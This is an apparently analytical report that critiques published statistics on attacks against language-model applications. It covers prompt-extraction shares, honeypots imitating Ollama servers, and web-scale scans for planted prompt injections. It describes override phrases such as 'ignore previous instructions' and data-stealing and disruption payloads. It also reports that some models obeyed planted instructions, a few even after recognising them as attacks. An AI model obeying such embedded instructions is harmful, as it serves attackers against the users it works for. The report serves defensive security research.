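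The rise could also be due to longer prompts. Check Point Research itself notes that prompts grew longer as agents became more common, because agents process web pages, documents and the output of other tools. Suppose 4,000 of every 100,000 prompts were long in March and the detector flagged 5% of those, giving 200 detections, or 0.2% of all prompts. If 20,000 were long in May and the detector still flagged 5%, there would be 1,000 detections, or 1%. Detections would have risen fivefold even though a long prompt was no more likely to contain an attack.

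This explanation works only if the published rate is a share of all prompts, as the text suggests. The accompanying chart shows a "median detection rate" for each length, which could instead mean the share of long prompts that the detector flagged. In that case, an increase in the number of long prompts would not by itself raise the rate, but an increase in their length could. For example, if a detector raises a false alarm on one passage in 1,000, it would flag about 0.2% of harmless prompts with two passages and about 1% of those with ten.

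The chapter does not define a long prompt or give the number of prompts or customers behind the chart. It is also unclear what Check Point took the median of. A median across customers would at least prevent one heavily attacked company from driving the curve. Check Point could test its interpretation by counting detections in tool results separately from those in users' messages. Some retrieved documents would still be counted with users' messages, because Check Point advises developers to submit them under the user role.

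Some 2026 telemetry measures how employees use AI tools rather than how attackers target applications. A 2026 Akamai report on enterprise AI risk advises security chiefs to focus monitoring on the 5% of employees who write most of the interactive prompts. Check Point Research reports that "high-risk" prompts doubled over the past year, in a discussion of how organisations expose themselves by adopting AI. An employee who pastes a customer list into a chatbot creates a risk without attacking anything, so these figures should not be counted as attacks.

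### Why extraction might come first

If extraction really does lead in customers' applications, an obvious reason is that it takes little effort. An attacker can attempt it by typing a single sentence into the same text box any customer uses, without knowing anything about the application. This helps explain why typed attacks outnumber those that require someone to plant a document and wait for an agent to read it. It does not explain why extraction outnumbers content-safety bypass, since asking a chatbot for something obscene is just as easy.

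System prompt extraction may be more common than other attacks because almost every LLM application has a system prompt, while only some can reach customer records or send email. Lakera notes that attempts to take confidential data from document stores arise only when an application is connected to real data. An analyst could test this explanation by looking only at applications that have both a system prompt and valuable data. If system prompt extraction were still the most common attack among them, a lack of other targets could not be the reason.

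A related explanation is the mix of applications in the sample. Suppose extraction makes up 70% of attacks on simple chatbots and 20% of attacks on agents, and every application receives the same number of attacks. With nine chatbots for every agent, extraction makes up 65% of attacks overall. If the vendor's customers replace chatbots with agents until the numbers are equal the next year, the share falls to 45%. A vendor comparing the two years might conclude that attackers had lost interest in system prompts, although the attacks on each type of application had not changed. Publishing separate shares for chatbots and agents would prevent this mistake.

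Lakera favours a different explanation, that attackers use the system prompt as a "blueprint" for further attacks. Meiri likewise claims that attackers increasingly map an application's logic, tools and guardrails before exploiting it. This is plausible for a skilled attacker, but Lakera's article doesn't report how many extraction attempts led to another attack. Without that count, a large number of attempts is weak evidence of reconnaissance, because people who were merely curious would produce the same total.

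Analysts could use the logs to help separate reconnaissance from curiosity. A curious person has little reason to continue after reading the system prompt, whereas an attacker gathering information should return and use it. Analysts could therefore check whether people who obtained the prompt went on to attack more often than people the model refused. Skill would complicate the comparison, because people who are good at extraction may also be more likely to attempt other attacks. Putting the name of a fictitious tool in the system prompt would be a cleaner test. Anyone who later asked the assistant to use that tool would almost certainly have got the name from the prompt, even if they had changed accounts. If nobody did, that would count against the reconnaissance explanation, though some attackers might use what they learned without naming the tool.

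Some extraction attempts may also come from developers and security teams, since asking for the system prompt is a quick way to test a guardrail. A vendor could estimate how much testing affects the shares by removing traffic from known testers and recalculating. The number of attempts per person would be a poor way to tell testers from attackers, because people with no malicious intent can be persistent too. The 947 volunteers in Bazinska and colleagues' trial made about 205 unique attempts each with nothing to gain but a place on a leaderboard.

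Finally, extraction may lead because detectors catch it more reliably than other attacks. Lakera says data from years of Gandalf gameplay feed directly into Lakera Guard. The original game asked players to trick a chatbot into revealing a password, so the product has had plenty of examples of people asking for hidden text. If extraction and other attacks were equally common, a detector that caught 90% of extraction attempts but only 60% of the others would make extraction 60% of detected attacks. To test for this, reviewers would need to label a random sample of all traffic, including requests the detector did not flag.

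These explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for some of the attempts. The two best supported are that extraction takes little effort and that nearly every application has a system prompt, because both follow from how the applications work. Reconnaissance has the least published evidence, even though vendors emphasise it. None of the vendor figures described here measure how much each explanation contributes to the 60%.

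The ranking also counts every attempt equally, regardless of strength. In Bazinska and colleagues' study, which tested attacks against several models, those in the public dataset scored 0.18 out of 1 on average, while the 210 strongest, which the researchers withheld, averaged 0.56. A category could therefore rank first because it has many weak attempts, while a smaller category contains most of the strong ones.

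### Do indirect attacks need fewer attempts?

Lakera's other main finding is that indirect attacks succeeded with fewer attempts than direct ones. Its article attributes this to early filters, which are less effective when a harmful instruction arrives in outside content. The download page says "significantly fewer attempts", and Mateo Rojas-Carulla, a head of research at Check Point, told Underhill that indirect attacks also had "broader impact". *A New Attack Path That Surprised Us This year*, a post by _Val_ on Check Point's user forum, called the finding one of the year's clearest signals. Check Point Research's 2026 report is more cautious and says indirect attacks "may require fewer direct interactions to succeed". None of these sources gives the number of attempts for either type.

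Counting attempts until success requires knowing which attempts succeeded. Lakera knows this for players because the game scores every attempt. A guardrail in a customer's application usually has only the text it screened and its own decision. The comparison may therefore be based largely on game data, though Lakera does not say so.

If it does, the comparison has a serious weakness. The game fixes both the goal and the route of attack in each scenario. A player attacking the travel planner has to plant a malicious blog post, while a player in another scenario types directly into the application. A difference in attempts could then result from the goals rather than the route. Getting a travel planner to include a link may be easier than getting a chatbot to recite its whole system prompt. The scoring methods also differ between goals, so a score of 75 may be harder to reach in one scenario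 than in another.

In production, the two types of attack leave different records. A person typing into a chatbot sees each refusal and can try again immediately, and the log contains every failed attempt. Someone planting an instruction on a web page can first test it on a private copy of the agent, then publish only the version that works. The target's log might then contain only one of the attacker's fifty attempts. Planted instructions that no agent reads don't appear in the log.

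It is also unclear what counts as one indirect attempt. If 1,000 agents read the same malicious page and ten obey it, an analyst could record one attempt that succeeded ten times or 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate. The first method makes indirect attacks look far more effective than the second does.

Average attempt counts can also mislead when they include only successful attackers. Suppose 100 people each make ten direct attempts. Ninety of them succeed on the tenth, and the other ten give up. Another 100 people each make one indirect attempt, and five succeed. The successful indirect attackers needed one attempt on average, compared with ten for the successful direct attackers, even though only 5% of indirect attempts worked, compared with 9% of direct ones (90 out of 1,000).

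Lakera's claim may still be right, since many filters were built to inspect what users type. A fair test would give players the same application, model and goal, and randomly assign them to type the attack or hide it in a document. Researchers would count every attempt, including those by players who gave up. Bazinska and colleagues already assigned players to models at random, so they could run this test by changing the game's scenarios.

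## What do decoy LLM servers attract?

The vendors' figures come from applications that people use. Researchers also count attacks on decoy servers, or honeypots. Many of these decoys imitate Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own machine. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from that machine, but owners often open it to the internet to use it from elsewhere. Ollama doesn't require a login, so anyone who finds an open server can list its models, use them, and download or create others (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*).

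### How a honeypot imitates a model server

Ollama has one endpoint that lists the installed models, another that gives the software version, and others that accept prompts. A honeypot has to return a plausible response at each one, but it doesn't need a model. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a honeypot called Ollure at the Technical University of Denmark and describe it in *OllamaDrama*. Ollure lists well-known models it doesn't have, and it delays its replies because a server without a model would otherwise respond too quickly. The researchers based the delays on timings of real responses. A request for a model that isn't yet in memory takes nearly a minute, and a simulated download of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about eight and a half minutes.

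Ollure comes in two versions. The simple version gives the same reply to every prompt. The adaptive version keeps track of each caller, so a model the caller asked to download appears in the list of models next time. It can also do simple sums and repeat a word on request, because many callers ask for that.

A honeypot has no customers to separate from attackers, so all contact with it is suspicious, though not necessarily malicious. Shodan and Censys, which index machines connected to the internet, routinely contact public addresses, and so do researchers looking for flaws to report. Elzer and colleagues therefore do not treat every request as an attack.

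The indexes can also lead other people to a decoy. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes one that Shodan discovered within three hours of its launch. An hour later, callers began testing what it could do. The server received more than 113,000 requests in a month, but only 23% (about 26,000) came from people looking for AI capabilities or trying to exploit models and agents. Much of the rest would probably have reached any new web server, so most of the traffic counted for an "AI honeypot" can be unrelated to AI.

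### Four decoys over 84 days

Elzer and colleagues ran one simple and one adaptive decoy in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt, and another pair on their university's network. Between 29 June and 20 September 2026, the four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 source addresses. In 79.36% of the interactions, the caller only requested information about the service or its models. In another 19%, the caller sent input to a model, and 1.4% were attempts to download, create, upload or delete models.

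Most of the prompts were also tests. Of about 56,000 prompts, 57% were arithmetic questions such as 7 times 8. Others asked for the capital of France or told the model to spell a random word backwards. Elzer and colleagues think the callers wanted to confirm that a model was working and find out which one it was. Another 4,148 prompts asked about the model or the system around it. These include attempts to extract the system prompt and simple questions such as "What model are you exactly?" Even with those questions counted, this category makes up only 7% of the prompts, far below the nearly 60% that Lakera reports for extraction alone.

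Only 19 prompts, about one in 3,000, asked for toxic content, such as a recipe for methamphetamine. Elzer and colleagues found this number remarkably low because callers had also made 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, which are altered so that they no longer refuse requests. One possible explanation is that a person who can choose which model the server runs has little need to jailbreak one that refuses. Another is that most callers were still checking whether the server worked and never went on to use it.

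A small number of callers tried to exploit the server itself. Some gave a file path where Ollama expects a model's name, hoping to reach stored passwords or cloud credentials. Others tried to make the server connect to private areas of its network, or to install cryptocurrency-mining software. In 29 cases, a caller tried to create a model under the name of a well-known one. Another 27 requests would have changed a model's instructions so that it asked users for Bitcoin. One caller created a fantasy character called Drakonchik and instructed it to recruit students for a supposed research consortium. Callers also asked models to use tools for reading and writing files.

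These attempts varied in competence. One caller worked through a list of known software flaws, identified by their official numbers, but some of the numbers didn't exist or belonged to unrelated products. Ollure carries out none of the instructions it receives, so its records show what callers tried but not whether it would have worked on a real server.

### Requests and callers give different rankings

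Elzer and colleagues counted both requests and source addresses for each endpoint. The table omits four endpoints with fewer than 250 requests each.

| What the endpoint does | Requests | Rank by requests | Source addresses | Rank by addresses | Requests per address |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lists models, in Ollama's format | 102,795 | 1 | 979 | 3 | 105 |
| Lists models, in OpenAI's format | 60,949 | 2 | 203 | 6 | 300 |
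| Answers a single prompt | 52,994 | 3 | 1,013 | 2 | 52 |
| Gives the software version | 42,783 | 4 | 515 | 4 | 83 |
| Lists models in memory | 16,477 | 5 | 348 | 5 | 47 |
| Gives details of one model | 4,408 | 6 | 128 | 8 | 34 |
| Downloads a model | 3,832 | 7 | 45 | 9 | 85 |
| Root page | 3,429 | 8 | 1,072 | 1 | 3 |
| Holds a conversation | 2,841 | 9 | 174 | 7 | 16 |

The root page (the server's front page) ranks eighth by requests but first by addresses. Many callers looked at it a few times and did not return. Model downloads drew slightly more requests than the root page, but these came from only 45 addresses, while about 24 times as many addresses visited the root page. One of the four decoys received 3,593 of the 3,832 download requests (94%). Reporting only that attackers attempted thousands of downloads would be accurate, but it would hide how few addresses were involved and that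 most of the requests went to one server.

The requests are just as unevenly distributed among callers. The median address made two requests to a simple decoy or three to an adaptive one. The busiest address made 63,690 requests to a simple decoy, 22% of all those the study recorded. The average across all addresses was 104 requests, but hardly any callers made close to that many.

The number of addresses is a better guide to how many people are involved, but it may be too high. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, and 8% contacted all four. Elzer and colleagues suggest that either few operators scan widely, or some do so while spreading the work across many addresses. If the second explanation is right, a single operator could account for dozens of the 2,793 addresses.

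### Two addresses behind a surge

GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning, is the source of the *Lakera Bulletin*'s figure of more than 91,000 attack sessions. Its Ollama honeypots recorded 91,403 sessions from October 2025 onwards, as Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) reported in January. Of these, 80,469 came during a surge that SOCRadar's *Enumeration Campaign* dates from 28 December to 8 January.

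GreyNoise lists two source addresses for the surge, one with 49,955 sessions and the other with 30,514. Together they account for all 80,469 sessions in the surge and 88% of the total. GreyNoise treats them as a single campaign.

The total is therefore very weak evidence of a trend. Without those two addresses, GreyNoise would have counted 10,934 sessions. If the count began on 1 October, that is roughly 120 a day, compared with more than 7,000 a day during the surge. A monthly chart would show a sharp rise at the end of the year, but the rise would mainly reflect when and for how long one operator ran a script. To find out whether attacks were becoming more common, GreyNoise would have to compare the number of separate campaigns across several periods, using the same honeypots throughout.

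GreyNoise has better evidence about what the operator wanted. The script tried more than 73 model endpoints from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, using harmless prompts such as "hi" and a question about the number of US states. GreyNoise concludes that a professional was building a list of misconfigured servers that would give free access to paid models. Both addresses had a history of attempts to exploit more than 200 other software flaws. Hosting companies rent out both addresses, so some of that history could be an earlier tenant's, but the systematic choice of models fits GreyNoise's conclusion.

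A smaller campaign in the same data came from 62 addresses in 27 countries. Its operators tried to trick servers into contacting an address the operators chose, a technique called server-side request forgery. GreyNoise thinks they were probably security researchers or people looking for flaws in return for rewards. If so, the total of 91,403 sessions overstates the number of hostile acts, although most of the sessions probably were criminal. A count of addresses would be more misleading, because 62 of the 64 addresses in the two campaigns probably did not belong to criminals.

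Other honeypots recorded the same test question. On 18 January, Stevens (2026) reported in *How many states are there in the United States?* that it appeared repeatedly in his logs. He thought the callers wanted to use open models, not necessarily to exploit them. This use of other people's models is called LLMjacking, and it can be a business. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions on a Pillar Security honeypot over 40 days in December and January. Some came from an operation that, according to Pillar Security, found open servers, checked that they worked and resold access to them.

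### The same concentration in other decoys

Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, has published two sets of honeypot results that are relevant to GreyNoise's. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* shows that people were still using the same request-forgery technique between 24 March and 11 April 2026, though Zenity recorded only a few dozen requests from three addresses.

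Zenity disagrees with GreyNoise about who was responsible. It accepts that researchers often use this technique but concludes that these callers were scouting for vulnerable servers. It bases this partly on the fact that security services had already flagged the addresses as malicious, and partly on the fact that one address belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Neither reason is strong, because a service may flag an address just for scanning a lot, and many unrelated people share a Tor address. The Danish decoys later received requests of the same form, with the word "rogue" in the same position. That suggests a shared tool, which both researchers and criminals can download.

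The other set covers far more traffic. Between 22 February and 3 June 2026, Zenity Labs recorded roughly 60,000 requests checking whether a server was working, from 235 addresses, and about 31,000 requests for the list of models, from about 1,000 addresses. Zenity calls the model-list requests "the largest single signal", which is true only if one counts addresses, not requests.

Two callers account for much of the difference. One sent "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times, or 20,952 requests in all. Another sent "hello" about 23,000 times across 31 models while trying 40 different access keys. If Zenity counted both callers among its 60,000 checks, as the prompts suggest is likely, they made up nearly three quarters of them. Zenity considers the activity malicious because of its volume and because security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. Volume is weak evidence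 when so much of it comes from two callers' scripts. The access keys are stronger evidence, because someone who tries one key after another is trying to get in without permission.

Yáñez and Tobón built HIVE-AI, a honeypot that imitates five kinds of AI service, mainly to test a system for analysing attacks. According to Elzer and colleagues, it received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days at a single site. That is 834 requests a day, close to the average of 866 for each Danish decoy, but the four Danish decoys ranged from 244 to 1,859 a day, so the similarity means little. HIVE-AI's callers made about 14 requests each on average, compared with 104 in the Danish study. When traffic is this uneven, one persistent script can determine whether a honeypot's daily rate looks high or low.

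### What a fixed reply can hide

A caller who asks for 7 times 8 and gets an unrelated stock reply has good reason to leave. If the caller does leave, the honeypot records only a harmless arithmetic question, not what the caller meant to do next. The Danish study offers some evidence that better replies keep callers engaged. In Frankfurt, the adaptive decoy received 3,593 download requests and the simple one 144, from nearly equal numbers of addresses (32 and 29). The adaptive decoy added each download to its list of models, which may have encouraged callers to continue. But one or two scripts could also have caused the difference, and on the university network the counts were much closer, at 60 and 35.

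The two simple decoys, however, received more total requests than the adaptive ones (203,303 compared with 87,584), from similar numbers of addresses. Elzer and colleagues associate the higher volume with long runs of automated retries and probing. A simple decoy can therefore record more requests while revealing less about what callers want.

Some callers may recognise a decoy before they send anything. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found that more than 70% of the apparent Ollama hosts in one Amazon network offered 49 or more services each, whereas none at Hetzner, another hosting company, offered more than 26. Censys believed many of the Amazon hosts were honeypots and excluded every host with more than 45 services from its count of open Ollama servers. Attackers could apply the same rule. Careful attackers are the most likely to do this, so traffic to decoys of this kind probably overrepresents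 careless attackers.

Decoys that run real software can record later stages of an attack. In August 2026, Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* described attacks on decoy versions of several tools for building agents and managing access to models. Attackers exploited flaws in software that connects models to tools, and some installed cryptocurrency miners. Others searched a running program's memory for the master key to its model accounts, a step that requires knowledge of that particular program. The security company Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a tool for building agents, and watched an intruder steal the decoy's credentials and then try to misuse its AI agent. Akamai's own LLM decoy captured a program that opened a back door and installed a miner.

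Wiz also reports prompt injections meant to make agents run commands. The attackers could not see the results, so they had the command contact a domain they controlled to confirm that it had run. Wiz did not capture the prompts, so the example in its post is a reconstruction based on the commands its servers ran and on published injection techniques. An attacker can also run commands through an ordinary software flaw, and without the prompts, readers cannot check which route these attackers took. The study is good evidence that skilled attacks on these tools occur, but it does not show how often, because Wiz does not report the number of requests, addresses or decoys.

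Attackers sometimes reveal their plans to a decoy. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), a Symantec honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests, most of them reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for configuration files. One group of operators took the decoy for a live model and sent it the complete instructions for an attack agent with about 74 tools. The agent was supposed to find new targets, steal their data and install miners while the model's owner paid for the computing. The decoy recorded the instructions without running them, so the researchers learned the plan in detail but not whether it would have worked.

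Elzer and colleagues, by contrast, did not record anyone using their decoys to attack third parties. Zenity Labs did see outsiders connect their own agents to its decoys, but the evidence in one case it analysed was 18 requests. Activity this rare could easily be missing from any one study.

Operators have a good reason not to let callers go further. As Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* puts it, a decoy that is too rigid "teaches you close to nothing", but attackers could harm other people with one that is too permissive. Giving the Symantec callers a working model would have risked helping them break into real companies.

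### Why protected applications record different attacks

A shop's support assistant and an open Ollama server attract different people because they offer different things. People reach the assistant through the shop's website, and the shop may rent the model from a provider, so a program that scans the internet for open model servers may never find it. An attacker has more targets there, such as customer records, refunds and the developer's instructions.

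An Ollama decoy appears to offer computing power to steal, but it has no customers and no valuable data. It therefore misses ordinary customers who become curious about an application's system prompt and try to extract it. It also doesn't retrieve reviews or read email, so an attacker has no document to poison. Elzer and colleagues recorded no indirect prompt injections, but their decoys received no third-party content, so they would have recorded none however common such attacks were.

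After GreyNoise published its findings, Zenity searched its customers' telemetry for the same source addresses, test prompts and callback domains. Zenity's *GreyNoise Findings* reports no matches. That result would be expected if the scanners were looking for open servers and Zenity's customers did not run their agents on them. The check covered only the agents Zenity could monitor and the campaigns GreyNoise had described, so it does not show that those customers escaped other scans.

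Honeypots are more informative about real servers that their owners have left open. In November 2026, the security company Rapid7 examined the lists of models on 7,675 open Ollama servers. Cornelißen reports that it found signs of access by strangers on 4,209 of them, or 54.8%. On 3,091 servers, the list contained marker names like those a scanner might leave to test whether it can make changes, and on 1,817 it contained models downloaded from a bare numerical address. One operator could have left the same marker on thousands of machines, so the number of affected servers is a poor measure of the number of intruders. That count also leaves out anyone who used a model without adding one, because that would not change the list.

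## How common are instructions planted on web pages for AI systems?

Guardrail telemetry and decoy servers reveal little about indirect injection, because many sensors never receive the pages an agent reads and the decoys retrieved no web pages. Gavish points out that such an attack may not require any user input.

Researchers therefore search the web for the instructions themselves. They can count the instructions they find, but planting an instruction is only the first of four stages in a harmful attack. An AI system must then read the instruction, obey it, and cause harm as a result. For example, someone might post a kettle review telling AI assistants to ask customers for their card numbers. The instruction has no effect until an assistant retrieves the review. Even then, the assistant may ignore it, or ask for a card number that no customer provides.

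### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases associated with prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts and produced 27,860 candidate matches. The researchers confirmed 12,075 of these, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. They accepted matches in HTTP headers, the metadata a server sends before a page, without reviewing them.

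These counts give two prevalence figures:

- Pages: 9,676 / 1.2 billion ≈ 8.1 per million
- Hosts: 285 / 24.8 million ≈ 11.5 per million

Counting pages is better for estimating how often an agent will come across a planted instruction, because agents load pages. Counting hosts is better for estimating how many website owners plant them, though one owner can run several hosts and a blogging platform can serve thousands of owners. A single site can also have a large effect on the page rate. If one site had 2,700 of the affected pages and removed the text from its template, the page rate would fall from 8.1 to 5.8 per million, while the host rate would hardly change.

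An agent that loaded 100 pages a day, chosen at random from the archive, would reach an affected page about once every 3.4 years. Even a well-placed sensor would record few indirect injections of this kind. But agents don't choose pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found that instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and were concentrated on those ranked between 100,000 and a million. An agent that mostly visits well-known sites should encounter fewer instructions than the average suggests. Exceptions include job listings and shopping, where rates were higher even on some popular sites.

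The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan for examples, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The additional cases can't help estimate prevalence because they came from a targeted search. They account for 1,757 of the hosts (86%), so most of the study's host figures describe what that search found rather than the web in general.

### Who plants them, and why

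Most of the instructions are copies of one another. Khodayari and colleagues grouped prompts that shared most of their words and found 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of cases. The most common template appeared 3,504 times, on 2,722 pages, while 144 templates appeared only once.

The researchers then sorted the instructions by aim. One instruction can have several aims, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

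| Aim | Example | Instructions | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disrupt the AI system | Print "cabbage" five million times | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | Do not train on this page | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | Begin a job application with "I AM A BOT" | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Override with no clear purpose | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
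| Promote a person, product or source | Write only a positive review | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal data | Email any API keys to an address | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two often occur together. One prompt in their collection tells the model to return random numbers, then says that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property. Its author seems to have wanted to punish scrapers. At least 1,299 hosts had both an instruction to produce garbage and a notice protecting personal information (1,840 + 1,501 − 2,042). Much of the "offensive" majority may therefore be website owners trying to make their pages useless to companies that copy them.

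The location of the text supports this reading. About 78% of the instructions were in the site's own content, and another 20% were in content hosted on third-party platforms. Only 1.4%, or roughly 215, came from user interactions, the category that would include a poisoned kettle review. Very little of what the scan found fits the most familiar account of indirect injection, in which a stranger plants text on somebody else's page. But reviews and messages behind a login were mostly outside the archive, so this type of attack may be more common elsewhere.

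The aims also differ greatly from those in Lakera's data, where system-prompt extraction was the most common. Only 9 of the 15,387 planted instructions were requests for the system prompt. A likely reason is that a person typing into a chatbot sees the reply, while the author of a web page sees it only if the agent can also send it somewhere the author can read it.

### Searching for overrides and finding them

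Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions are task overrides, which tell the model to drop its earlier instructions or its current task. They conclude that attackers replace instructions directly rather than rely on subtle persuasion.

Much of this result follows from the method. The search phrases come from known injection patterns, and all 21 examples in the paper's table of real prompts contain some version of "ignore previous instructions". The search would have missed a page that called a product the experts' choice and politely suggested that AI readers mention it, unless the page also contained one of the 3,963 phrases.

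Suppose the web contains 10,000 planted instructions that use an override and 10,000 that use only persuasion. If the search phrases match 90% of the first group and 1% of the second, the search will find 9,000 overrides and 100 persuasive instructions. Overrides would make up 98.9% of the results but half of what people planted. The 99% figure is therefore good evidence about the instructions these phrases can find, but very weak evidence about the rest. Similarly, a filter built around the 54 templates might catch 95% of the cases in this collection but a much smaller share of all planted instructions.

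To check for this bias, researchers could read a random sample of pages that matched no phrase, but they would have to read about 124,000 pages to expect to find one unknown instruction if these were as rare as the known ones. Khodayari and colleagues suggest more practical signals for future searches, such as hidden text and headers with names like "X-AI". A search based on how a page hides its text would depend less on the text's wording.

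Results from a social network for AI agents also suggest that the wording of attacks varies with the setting. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments that 27,269 agents produced on Moltbook over nine days. They classified 31.9% of the attacks as social engineering and only 3.7% as prompt injection. These are shares of attempts, so they don't show which type works better, although the researchers say social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection. Moltbook also differs from the open web because agents write the posts, but a search for override phrases there could easily have missed the social engineering attacks.

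### Would the instructions work?

To test the instructions, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct prompts at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers inspected each result by hand.

| Format given to the model | Obeyed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---:|---:|
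| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The "up to 8%" compliance rate in the paper's abstract is for the three smallest models on plain text, about 24 of 300 runs. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, obeyed in 5 of their 800 runs. The test included no Claude or Gemini models.

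Khodayari and colleagues think plain text is riskier because it lacks the HTML markup that shows an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. The low rates for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading, because those formats were often too long for the model to process. In six runs, the model recognised the instruction as an attack but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

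About half of the planted instructions (7,887 of 15,387) were in HTTP headers. Of the four formats, only the raw response includes headers, so an agent that receives only the text of a page won't receive them. Models almost never obeyed instructions in the raw response format. The whole collection contains 5,325 pages with an instruction in the body of the response, so the rate of such pages in Common Crawl can't be higher than 4.4 per million.

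The researchers sampled each distinct prompt once, however many pages it appeared on, so the 1.6% success rate is not an estimate of the share of affected pages whose attacks would succeed. If the most common template worked every time, or never did, the rate weighted by page would be quite different. The test also can't show whether a prompt could make a model delete a database or send money, because the task only allowed the model to write a summary.

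The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They describe their count as a lower bound on explicit, text-based injections, because the search may have missed obfuscated, implicit, non-English and new wordings, and all instructions in images. Common Crawl also underrepresents pages behind a login, and a hostile site could show its instructions only to particular AI agents. The trials did not measure whether an instruction would affect an agent's later actions. However, the count is not a lower bound on attacks, because it includes copyright notices and checks for automated job applicants.

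### A 32% rise from an unknown base

In April 2026, Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande of Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a scan of the same archive. They first searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's model Gemini to classify each match by its purpose and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The Gemini step was necessary because most raw matches came from research papers, teaching material and security articles that quote injections to explain them.

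Most of the real instructions were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes one prank that told assistants to tweet like a bird. One site tried to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some instructions to delete the files on a user's machine. It thought the deletion example it published was unlikely to succeed, and it found few signs that attackers were using the advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025.

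Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases in either month. If the scans found 25 malicious pages in November and 33 in February, chance could easily explain the difference of 8 pages, which would have a standard error of about 7.6. A rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be far too large for chance if the pages were independent, but pages that share a template are not independent.

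Changes in the archive's size could also affect the count. Google says each monthly version contains 2 to 3 billion pages, but doesn't say whether it adjusted for the difference. If the archive had grown from 2.2 to 2.9 billion pages, the count would have risen by 32% even if malicious instructions had become no more common per page.

The study by Khodayari and colleagues suggests that the rise may have started from a small base. They found 13 attempts to steal data and 157 harmful commands, on at most 34 hosts. If Google's malicious category was similar in size, one or two websites adding a line to their templates could have produced the whole rise. The comparison is rough because Google scanned more pages and used its own definitions.

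A scan also counts instructions that are still online, no matter when they were planted. Khodayari and colleagues checked Internet Archive copies of the affected pages and found that 66% of those with a copy from a year earlier already had an instruction then. To measure new activity, Google would need to count the pages where an instruction had appeared since the previous scan, and it could report removals separately.

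### How the press described Google's findings

Google wrote that attackers were "experimenting", and its post does not describe any agent that obeyed a planted instruction. But AI News (2026) reported that public web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. In the article's main example, a candidate's website makes a recruitment agent email out the employee directory. This example is hypothetical and does not come from Google's post.

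Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that, according to Google and the security company Forcepoint, attackers were now executing such attacks against production AI systems. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* was more careful and described a web slowly filling with "traps", a word that doesn't imply any attack has succeeded. SecurityWeek's account was the closest to Google's. Its headline included both the increase and the low sophistication of the attacks, but the article repeated the 32% figure without mentioning that the base was missing.

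The stronger language comes from Forcepoint's own post, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026), where Sewani writes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes". Sewani doesn't identify any agent that did this. The evidence is ten live pages containing planted instructions, which Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases, all versions of "ignore previous instructions" or "if you are an LLM". Sewani doesn't say how many pages Forcepoint examined, so the ten cases can't show how common such pages are.

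Some of the ten may not be attacks. One contains an instruction for an AI assistant to hand over a secret API key and not to "spit out the flag". In hacking competitions, a flag is hidden text that contestants must find, so this page could be part of a puzzle. Another has a comment labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as a disguise, but the site's staff could equally have been joking. Sewani also sees shared wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more shared wording but say their data do not show coordination. People copying a popular joke would also produce shared wording.

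### Shares without totals

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research group, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026, based on its own telemetry. The paper describes 12 cases and reports that 28.6% of instructions were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past AI content moderation. It gives no totals, so readers can't tell how many instructions each percentage represents.

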